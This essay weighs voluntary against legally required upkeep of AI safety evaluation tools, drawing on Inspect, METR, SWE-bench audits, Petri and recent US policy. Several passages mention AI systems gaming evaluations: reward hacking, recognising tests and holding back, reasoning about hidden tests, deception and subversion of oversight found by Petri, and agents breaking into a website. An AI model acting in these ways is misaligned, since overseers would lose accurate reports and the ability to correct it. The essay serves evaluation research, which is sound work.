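# Should AI developers maintain their safety evaluation tools voluntarily or by law?

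## What safety evaluation tools are and why they need upkeep

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a user plan an attack. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators (people or organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its tests) run them too. The results influence whether a developer releases a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

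Evaluation tooling is everything that safety tests need: tasks, software, isolated test environments, scoring methods, human comparison data and records. It goes out of date quickly. Upkeep, or maintenance, is the continuing work of repairing, checking, updating and replacing it so that its results stay informative. Some people would let developers decide whether to do this work, some would make all of it a legal duty, and others would require it by law without specifying the methods. The best choice depends partly on what the work involves, and much of it is tedious and fiddly.

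### The parts of an evaluation

Inspect is a good example because it is free and many evaluators use it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, released it in May 2024. It is a harness, which is software that gives tasks to a model, runs its actions and records the results. According to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has three main components: a dataset, one or more solvers, and a scorer.

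The dataset holds the tasks. Each row pairs a prompt with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for the grader. The documentation's example is a version of the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can infer someone else's false belief. In one item, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry after Jackson leaves the room. The model must say where the boots were at the beginning, and the target is "bathtub".

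Solvers are the steps between the prompt and the final answer. The example has three: an instruction to reason step by step, the answer itself, and the model's criticism of that answer. Testers use solvers for elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or more computing time. Elicitation matters for safety because a developer who asks a model to write attack code only once, with a poor prompt, learns little about what a determined user could get out of it.

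The scorer compares the final output with the target. Sometimes a text match is enough, but answers to the Sally-Anne items are written in free prose, so a second model grades them.

Tests of dangerous abilities usually give the model tools and a computer and have it work through many steps, rather than just answer a question. To protect important machines, the harness runs the model's code in an isolated environment, or sandbox. UK AISI lists Docker, Kubernetes and several other systems that Inspect supports for this purpose.

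Evaluators also need human comparison data to interpret scores. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reports each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it measures human times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt the tasks, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals have about five years' experience on average.

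The last part is the logs, the full record of each run. METR starts six runs of every task, then searches the logs, both with software and manually, for reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing the task as intended. In theory the runs take about a day, but a whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing midway.

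A change to any of these parts can change the score. When METR moved its tests to Inspect from Vivaria, a harness it had written in 2023, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR (2026) found that two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. These differences lie inside wide confidence intervals, and METR thinks the harness explains only a small share of the changes in its estimates, but a score still depends on both the model and the harness.

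Inspect Evals is Inspect's companion collection of ready-made tests. UK AISI built it in 2024 with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that took on the maintenance. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same tests, with duplicated effort and little peer review. The collection includes Cybench, which tests offensive hacking, and AgentHarm, which tests whether safeguards hold, as well as general tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that the collection has more than 200 evaluations, and that the evaluator Apollo Research gave up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. Sharing tests saves work, but it also means that one error can reach everyone who uses them. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025),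 who maintained the collection, acknowledge this risk in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*.

### How the tools decay

Evaluation software depends on other people's software. Many tests fetch their tasks with *datasets*, a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Version 4.0.0 of the library ended support for dataset scripts, small programs that came with a dataset and assembled it on the user's machine, so users who had been getting data now got an error. The advice in the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* was to go back to an older version, and perhaps to downgrade a second library as well. One test affected was GAIA, which measures general assistant skills and is part of Inspect Evals. NelsonGc reported the failure on the test's discussion page in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*. In a 2025 appeal for funds,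 Arcadia Impact said the update had stopped evaluations from working entirely, though it gave no count. The appeal also describes a worse problem, in which a dependency changes and the test still runs, but differently, without anyone noticing.

The maintainers have since adapted the package to the newer library, but the problem recurs elsewhere. One test in Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) cannot run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because it depends on a library that installs only on 3.12 and lower.

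A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out a danger. METR has run into this problem twice. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of long tasks, which would take a human at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A saturated suite can show that a model is past a certain level, but not how far past or whether it falls short of a higher threshold.

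Test items can also be wrong from the start. The best measurements of this problem come from SWE-bench, a family of coding tests. SWE-bench measures ability, not safety, but it is useful here because OpenAI has examined its decay so closely. OpenAI had a safety reason to care, since it tracks coding ability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which dangers it tests for, when it tests for them, and what it does about the results. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real repair to a public software project. The model gets a description of the problem, writes a fix, and passes if the code satisfies tests that the model never sees.

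OpenAI had already cleaned the set once, in 2024, when three engineers looked at each of 1,699 problems and the company kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what that cleaning missed. The audit covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of these problems. The most common fault was a hidden test that required details the task never mentioned. One such test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution under any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

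The 59.4% applies only to the hard 27.6% of the set, where one would expect more faults. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. The true share of faulty tasks in the full set could be higher, since the auditors did not check the other 362.

OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the full set), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its advice. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June. Top models' scores on the benchmark had also risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which left little room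 to measure further progress.

SWE-bench Verified also suffered from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced pieces of the problems or of the official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, gave details of the problem and the fix word for word, including the line numbers of the change. This shows that the leak happened, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained from it. SWE-bench Pro showed milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from it.

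Keeping tasks private is the obvious defence, but it creates extra work. For each openly released model it tests, METR has to find a hosting provider that retains no data. Abbas and colleagues complain that there is no standard way to get results on someone else's private test set without risking a leak.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it does in ordinary use, the test is a poor guide to ordinary use, and if it holds back on a test of ability, its score comes out too low. This kind of damage is hard to count because the result can mislead even when each task is sound and the scorer is correct. A trace in OpenAI's audit shows some of this awareness, though not the harm. One task's tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes when the parameter was introduced,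 and its reasoning continued, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The prompt may have mentioned hidden tests, and only a coding score was at stake, but the model was trying to pass the tests as well as complete the task. According to Arcadia Impact, researchers already modify tests from Inspect Evals to study the problem.

### What faulty tasks do to a danger threshold

Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards once a model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the model can truly solve, and *b* the share of tasks on which the scorer wrongly rejects correct answers. If the faults fall on easy and hard tasks alike, then

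$$\text{observed score} = p(1-b)$$

If a model can solve 90% of the working tasks (*p* = 0.9) but 30% of all tasks are faulty (*b* = 0.3), its observed score is 63%. The model's true ability is far above the threshold, but its reported score is below it, so the safeguards stay off. With that many faulty tasks, no model can score above 70%, so only a perfect model would reach the threshold.

The value of 0.3 is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro, but the two don't measure quite the same thing. Some of the broken tasks there have the opposite fault, tests so lax that incomplete work passes. Lax testing was the main complaint of the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark, and of the agent-assisted review for 4.1%. Write *a* for the share of lax tasks and assume, at the extreme, that they pass everything. The score becomes

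$$p(1-b) + a(1-p)$$

The engineers' figures put *a* at 0.094 and *b* at about 0.247. With these values, the model with *p* = 0.9 scores about 69%, which is still below the threshold, while a weak model with *p* = 0.1 scores 16% rather than 10%. The same set of tasks therefore overstates the ability of weak models and understates that of strong ones.

If strict and unclear tasks were all impossible to pass, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Pro would be about 75%, yet one model scored 80.3%. Models evidently pass some of those tasks by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass tests for requirements missing from the description, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Contamination can therefore raise a score while faulty tasks lower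 it, and a score that looks about right may contain two errors that offset each other. Models can't have memorized a fresh, private set of hacking tasks, so the simple formula is probably more accurate there.

### The routine work

Large audits are the exception, and Abbas and colleagues describe the routine upkeep of Inspect Evals over eight months, when it held about 70 tests. Volunteers port a test from a published paper, and a partner checks the work on part of the data. Automated checks cover the custom tools and scorers and confirm that data on other sites is still reachable. Someone reads the logs to check that a strong model or a human can complete the tasks and that failures don't come from a crashed tool. The contributor then runs a leading model, whose score should be within 5% of the one in the original paper. Fairly often it isn't, because the original paper omitted settings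 such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

Contributors should run the whole dataset where they can, but to save money they often use a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and risks missing rare but important cases. Ten per cent of a 500-task set is 50 tasks, and a score near one half on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points. That is larger than the 5% margin, so chance alone can make a faulty port pass the check or a good one fail.

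Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To decide how many repeats are worth paying for, Abbas and colleagues run 100 questions ten times each and look for the number of repeats *K* at which

$$\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K} \ll \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$$

Here σᵢ² is the variance of a model's score on question *i* across repeats, and Var(x̄) is the variance of the average scores across questions. Once the left side is small compared with the right, more repeats add little precision. The maintainers also chose to report models' scores without special elicitation, to treat the models alike. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the scores are not an upper limit on what a model can do.

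Repairing an evaluation can make its old and new scores hard to compare. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes this problem with MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In February 2026 the maintainers removed a competition that had become unavailable, and a week later they raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. A newer model might now score higher because it has more time. Inspect Evals marks such changes with a new version number, so users can either rerun old models on the new version or run new models on the old one. Rerunning old models costs money and isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models after its January revision, in part because some were no longer publicly available. Running new models on the old version means using an evaluation that still has the problems the update fixed.

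In that revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It made most of the removals and changes because a task's description was confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or its scoring had errors. After the revision, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and that of one older version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on data since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite an improvement, and it very likely is, but anyone who had based a threshold on the old numbers would have had to decide which version to use.

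By May 2026 Inspect Evals held more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers wrote in *About the Register* that keeping up quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable". So since 8 May, others have had to host and maintain new tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. It runs some quality checks on listed tests, but most of these inform users and don't block the listing.

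### From habit to legal duty

A developer can be more or less bound to do any piece of this work. For example, its engineers might recheck the tasks in a hacking test once scores stop rising. If they do this only because they think it sensible, and the developer has never announced it, they can stop without anyone outside knowing. If the developer publishes a promise to do it, for instance in its safety framework, outsiders can at least complain when the promise disappears. If it makes the pledge to a government, officials also know about the commitment. None of these arrangements is law, so a developer that stops rechecking the tasks faces no legal penalty.

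A codified duty is a legal obligation that a public body can enforce. In the milder form, the law requires a developer to follow a plan it writes itself. The developer must then recheck its evaluation tasks only if the plan includes that step, and a vague plan leaves a regulator with very little to enforce. In the stronger form, a legislature, regulator or standards body decides that developers must recheck their tasks.

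Such a rule can specify the method (a sample of 20%, a match within 5%, a particular test), or it can require only that the scores remain informative and let the developer show how. A rule that followed OpenAI's February 2026 advice and named SWE-bench Pro would have required developers to use a test that OpenAI itself stopped endorsing within the year.

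## The case for leaving upkeep to developers

No law required OpenAI to audit SWE-bench Pro, and the company did not need any official's approval to withdraw its recommendation of the test. People who favour voluntary upkeep think the work should generally be done this way, because whoever works with a test every day is likely to notice first that it has stopped working and can replace it without asking permission.

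The US administration takes this side, at least in public. On 29 September 2026, after meeting technology executives, President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also doubted that outsiders could do the job: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

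### Why developers may be best placed

A more careful version of Trump's remark is that developers already have what testers need: the model before its release, enough computing time to run it repeatedly, and people who can tell from a log whether the model failed or a tool crashed. Developers also see new abilities first, sometimes while a model is still in training. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in June 2026, has written that nobody can see the leading edge of AI without "going in", as Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Developers can also pay more for skilled staff. The median US professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

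Hashim regrets this drift because the companies end up employing the experts who might have criticised them. Some of the developers' advantage is also a matter of choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which would let them know much of what the staff know.

A developer's speed is harder for an outsider to match. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House task force report. A law that named particular tests could become outdated just as fast, as METR's saturated suite suggests. A developer can drop a broken task the day someone finds it, but good replacements take longer whoever is in charge, because someone has to write the tasks and time people doing them.

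Developers also need working tests for their own purposes. A company that can't tell whether its new model codes better than the last one can't sensibly decide what to train next. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said more generally after the White House meeting that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." OpenAI's two audits fit that claim, but both concerned coding tests, where an accurate score helps the developer improve and sell its product. An accurate score on a hacking test may mean delaying a release or paying for more safeguards, so self-interest gives developers less reason to repair hacking tests.

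Another argument is that several methods catch more problems than a single prescribed one. METR could compare scores between harnesses only because it had two. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that the leading American developers and a few Chinese ones test each other's models before release.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose any single test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. Let *s* be the chance that something defeats every test at once, for example a model that recognises tests and holds back. Let *r* be the chance that a test misses for reasons of its own when that hasn't happened. With *k* tests,

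$$P(\text{all miss}) = s + (1-s)r^k$$

If the tests share no weakness (*s* = 0, *r* = 0.3), all three miss the ability only 2.7% of the time. If half of each test's 30% miss rate comes from a shared weakness (*s* = 0.15, *r* ≈ 0.18), all three miss it about 15% of the time, and adding more tests barely helps. The gain also depends on running the different tests on the same model. When each company tests only its own model with its own tools, every model is tested with only one company's methods. Musk's proposal would change that, but a general policy of leaving developers alone might not.

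A fixed legal test could also encourage developers to do only the minimum. Once a law names a test, a developer that passes it has met its legal duty, and one that runs a harder test risks finding a problem it must then deal with. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly worries that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise", but her remedy adds obligations, including a requirement that companies fix the faults evaluators find. A public test named in law could also easily be contaminated, meaning that its questions end up in models' training data.

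Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that patchwork regulation of other digital technologies has proved costly, confusing and self-defeating. Conflicting rules on upkeep could require a developer to maintain several official versions of much the same test. Londono does think a single federal statute that overrode state rules could do some good. Four days later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but warned that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

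### Petri

The best evidence that developers will do this work unasked is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic developed through its fellows programme and released free in October 2025. Petri tests a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people, flattering them or going along with harmful requests, rather than capabilities such as hacking.

A researcher using Petri starts with a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. One language model, the auditor, simulates the situation and interacts with the model under test over several turns. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for bad behaviour. To do the same by hand, researchers would have to build an environment, write the test cases, program a scorer and read the transcripts. According to Anthropic, Petri lets them try out an idea about a model's behaviour in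 minutes.

In the first run of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. Petri found behaviour including deception, subverting oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. The results don't measure how common this behaviour is in ordinary use, because Anthropic was looking for situations that would bring it out.

This design makes some upkeep easier. When a scenario becomes outdated, someone can write a new seed instead of building a new environment. But the auditor and the judge are also models, and replacing either can change the scores, as changing the harness can.

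Anthropic, which built Petri and gave it away, reports that it has used the tool in its alignment assessment, a check for unwanted tendencies, for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI, a government body, tried a pre-release version on Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

Anthropic has also kept improving Petri, which reached version 3.0 about seven months after its launch. Users can now adjust the auditor and the target model separately, and Anthropic has combined Petri with Bloom, its tool for studying a single behaviour in depth. The most interesting change is an add-on called Dish, which addresses the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Dish can run a test with the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) and the surrounding software that the model has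 in real use. Anthropic says this makes tests "far more realistic", although its announcement gives no figures. Still, this kind of upkeep is difficult, and Anthropic did it without any rule that mentioned Petri.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, in May 2026. Meridian Labs became Petri's steward, the organisation responsible for maintaining a tool that others use. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation.

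That reason complicates the case for developers. Anthropic had the experts, the models and a record of improving the tool, and it still concluded that a developer shouldn't be in charge of a test the whole industry relies on. The decision supports voluntary upkeep by an independent steward rather than by a developer.

In its announcement, Anthropic didn't promise Meridian Labs funding or engineers, or say who would pay for the work. Anthropic has a good reason to help if Petri runs into trouble, since it uses Petri on its own models. Because the code is open, someone else could also take over. But nobody has publicly committed to doing so, and Anthropic could lose its reason to help if it changes its testing methods.

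### Apollo's move to Inspect

As a user of evaluation tools, Apollo Research had to decide whether to keep maintaining its own harness, which had run tens of thousands of samples, or rely on Inspect. It lays out the reasons for each option in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

Apollo expected a common harness to save effort, because every evaluator has to solve the same problems of running many tasks at once and isolating the models. It had also found rewriting its tests for partners' software painful. With a common harness, teams could exchange tests and compare code.

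By switching to Inspect, however, Apollo would lose control over basic design. Type safety (catching mismatched kinds of data before they cause errors) was a priority in its own harness but not in Inspect. General software would also be more complicated than a tool made for one team, and new features might take longer to arrive. Moving the old tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

The responsiveness of Inspect's maintainers helped Apollo reach its decision. During the trial they often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours, and many features that Apollo wanted were ready the next morning. A formal rule-making process probably couldn't work that fast. Apollo was confident that the team would maintain Inspect "for at least a few years", but it had no guarantee, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals have since stopped taking on new tests.

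Apollo's choice of Inspect is in some tension with two of the arguments for developers. The responsive team worked at UK AISI, so the voluntary system relied on a government body for one of its most important tools. Apollo also hoped that others would adopt Inspect as the default. A shared harness makes the methods less independent of each other, although evaluators can still write different tasks for it.

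### Rules the industry makes for itself

Developers can also pay for tests together. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, has had over $10 million for safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters. The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute (a different organisation from Meridian Labs), announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

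Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in July 2026 and called for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He wrote that the testing of advanced models has to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that by mid-September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release.

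Such a standards body could keep a private set of tasks, repair each one once for all its members and retire those that had become too easy. But its members would have a conflict of interest, because they would decide how strictly to test themselves. FINRA, a private organisation, deals with this problem partly through law. US law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. A standards body would need similar legal backing to resemble FINRA closely, and it would then no longer be purely voluntary.

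On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. It describes four "layers of controls and audits":

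- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same thing.
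- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers mentions keeping tests current. The closest wording is "operating as intended". A strict auditor could argue that a saturated hacking test fails this standard, while a lenient one could note that the software still runs and produces a score. The accord doesn't settle which reading is correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common auditor or testing method.

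The companies also promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". They could use those meetings to agree on upkeep, such as how often to recheck tasks or when to retire a saturated test. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by someone who negotiated binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, finds that this promise is the only place where the companies say they "will" do anything. The pact's passage on the four layers gives only what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. The pact's ending is a little firmer, describing each company as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, but it has no deadline and no way to check whether companies comply.

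In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, the blogger thezvi nevertheless considers the accord real, if small, progress. Under the accord, progress on upkeep depends on what the companies agree to at their meetings.

### Pressure without penalties

Critics object that nobody can enforce the accord. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it has no penalties and that companies needn't publish the results of their audits. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports a related complaint from Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, that terms such as "robust internal controls" are undefined and that no way to measure them has been proposed. A developer could therefore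 let its hacking test become outdated and still claim in good faith to have kept its word.

Supporters can reply that a company may have plenty to lose even without a fine. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and later founded an institute that campaigns for independent audits, expects some of the pressure to come from business. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that large customers could refuse to buy a model without an audit, and that the insurance industry, which he says moves fast, could refuse to cover companies that rely on unaudited AI.

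This is a forecast, and Brundage also complains that developers currently "kind of write their own rules". Customers' ability to push for upkeep depends on what they can see. A buyer can easily ask whether an audit took place, but finding out whether the auditor used worn-out tests takes expertise and access to the logs. An insurer with money at stake might pay for that. An ordinary customer probably wouldn't, so a developer could keep a good reputation for a long time despite poor upkeep.

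Lawsuits also give developers a reason to keep their tests and records in order, because they may have to defend their testing in court. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits usually follow harm, and few people have grounds to sue over an outdated test before it has led to harm.

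US law also bans deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that misled customers about its safety tests. A published promise therefore has some legal force if it is specific enough to break. Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI.

The threat of new law can also give developers a reason to maintain their tools. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, and companies likewise intended their promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) to last until regulation covered the same issues. But the threat works only if companies believe it. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, though Speaker Johnson has said that "a little oversight" would be appropriate.

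The administration has also shown that it can intervene without a new statute. In June 2026 it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. A developer might well maintain its tests to avoid such treatment. However, Hashim notes that officials had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release, so OpenAI couldn't have known which tests to repair to satisfy them.

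## The case for making upkeep a legal duty

Under a legal duty, a developer would at least know beforehand what it had to maintain. Supporters of such a duty expect even well-meaning companies to neglect their tests when other people would suffer most of the harm, when upkeep gets expensive, or when the manager who cared about it leaves. They also expect some companies never to start maintaining their tests.

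### Where voluntary upkeep falls short

If an outdated test fails to show that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, most victims of a resulting attack will have no connection with the developer. The company may lose customers and face lawsuits, but it bears only part of the harm, so it has reason to spend less on upkeep than the danger warrants. Testing can also affect outsiders directly. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports on a year in which tests of AI agents' hacking ability affected business and government websites.

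The argument from incentives also appears in *AI System Evaluations*, an older report from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. The report quotes the Center for American Progress, a think tank, which told the government that voluntary measures were insufficient because audits must affect "what developers care about most."

A simple model gives an idea of the shortfall. Let *H* be the harm from a missed danger and λ the share of it that the developer would bear. Suppose the chance of a miss starts at *m*₀ and halves with every *c* dollars of upkeep. A developer that looks only at its own costs picks the spending *x* that minimises

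$$x + \lambda H m_0\, 2^{-x/c}$$

To minimise the cost to everyone, it would have to use λ = 1. As long as the developer spends anything at all, the difference between the two amounts is

$$c \log_2(1/\lambda)$$

and the chance of a miss that remains is 1/λ times as high as it should be. Say the developer would bear an eighth of the harm and $5 million halves the chance of a miss. It then spends $15 million too little and leaves the chance eight times too high. These numbers are invented, and real upkeep probably doesn't keep halving the risk so neatly, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them.

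A penalty can offset what a developer saves by neglecting upkeep. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would fine developers up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If upkeep were among the duties it enforced, fifteen days of neglect could cost the developer in the example as much as it had saved. Lawsuits could in principle have the same effect, but a victim would have to prove that better-maintained tests would have caught the danger.

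The cost of upkeep also comes at a bad time for developers. METR's enlarged suite was nearly saturated within about a month, and replacing long tasks means paying experts for days of work. A developer faces that expense when a new model has just outgrown its tests. It would learn more than ever from a new test then, but it probably also wants to release the model soon. If only its own safety framework requires the upkeep, it can rewrite the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. Congress can weaken a law too, but it has to do so in public and isn't under pressure to release a model.

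Then there are the developers that promise nothing. Suppose six companies each have one dangerous model. Five of them maintain their tests well and have a 2% chance of missing the danger, while the sixth has a 30% chance. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one company misses is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \times 0.7 \approx 37\%$$

The total falls only to 33% if the five careful companies halve their rate, but it falls to 19% if a law makes the careless company bring its rate down to 10%. Voluntary improvements tend to come from companies that are already careful, where they help least.

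This argument fits poorly with most proposals, though, because they cover developers based on size. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Its stricter outside assessments would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A careless company below these thresholds would not have to change its practices.

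Finally, voluntary upkeep lasts only as long as someone wants to pay for it, and Petri, for example, has no publicly committed funder. Under a legal duty, a new manager who wanted to cut the work would have to explain the cut to a regulator. The law can also require a company to name someone accountable for the work. Under the proposals Anthropic published in June 2026, every safety framework would identify the corporate officer accountable for carrying it out, and the company would certify each year that it had complied.

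### Duties to test and duties to maintain

Anthropic is now among the companies asking for binding rules. It has argued for going "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Its *Advanced AI Framework* would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic (2026) adds that a threshold based on what models can do may make sense later. Such a threshold would cover a small, careless developer, but a regulator would need working tests to apply it.

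Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would get access to their most capable models and the unredacted risk report.

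These are duties to run tests and report on them. The framework recommends penalties for a developer that fails to conduct required evaluations, but not for one that conducts them with broken tools. Each risk report should give a representative picture of "what the developer knows" about its models' dangerous capabilities. But a developer that has never rechecked its hacking tasks doesn't know that a third of them are faulty, so it could comply fully and still mislead both itself and the report's readers.

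The outside evaluator might notice that a developer's tests have worn out. Its review would have to address the risk report's "analytical rigor", and a good evaluator would ask when the developer last checked its tasks, but the framework doesn't require that question. In one version of Anthropic's enforcement scheme, an agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time and access, or if someone found a significant risk of catastrophe, but worn-out tests aren't a separate ground for action.

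In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

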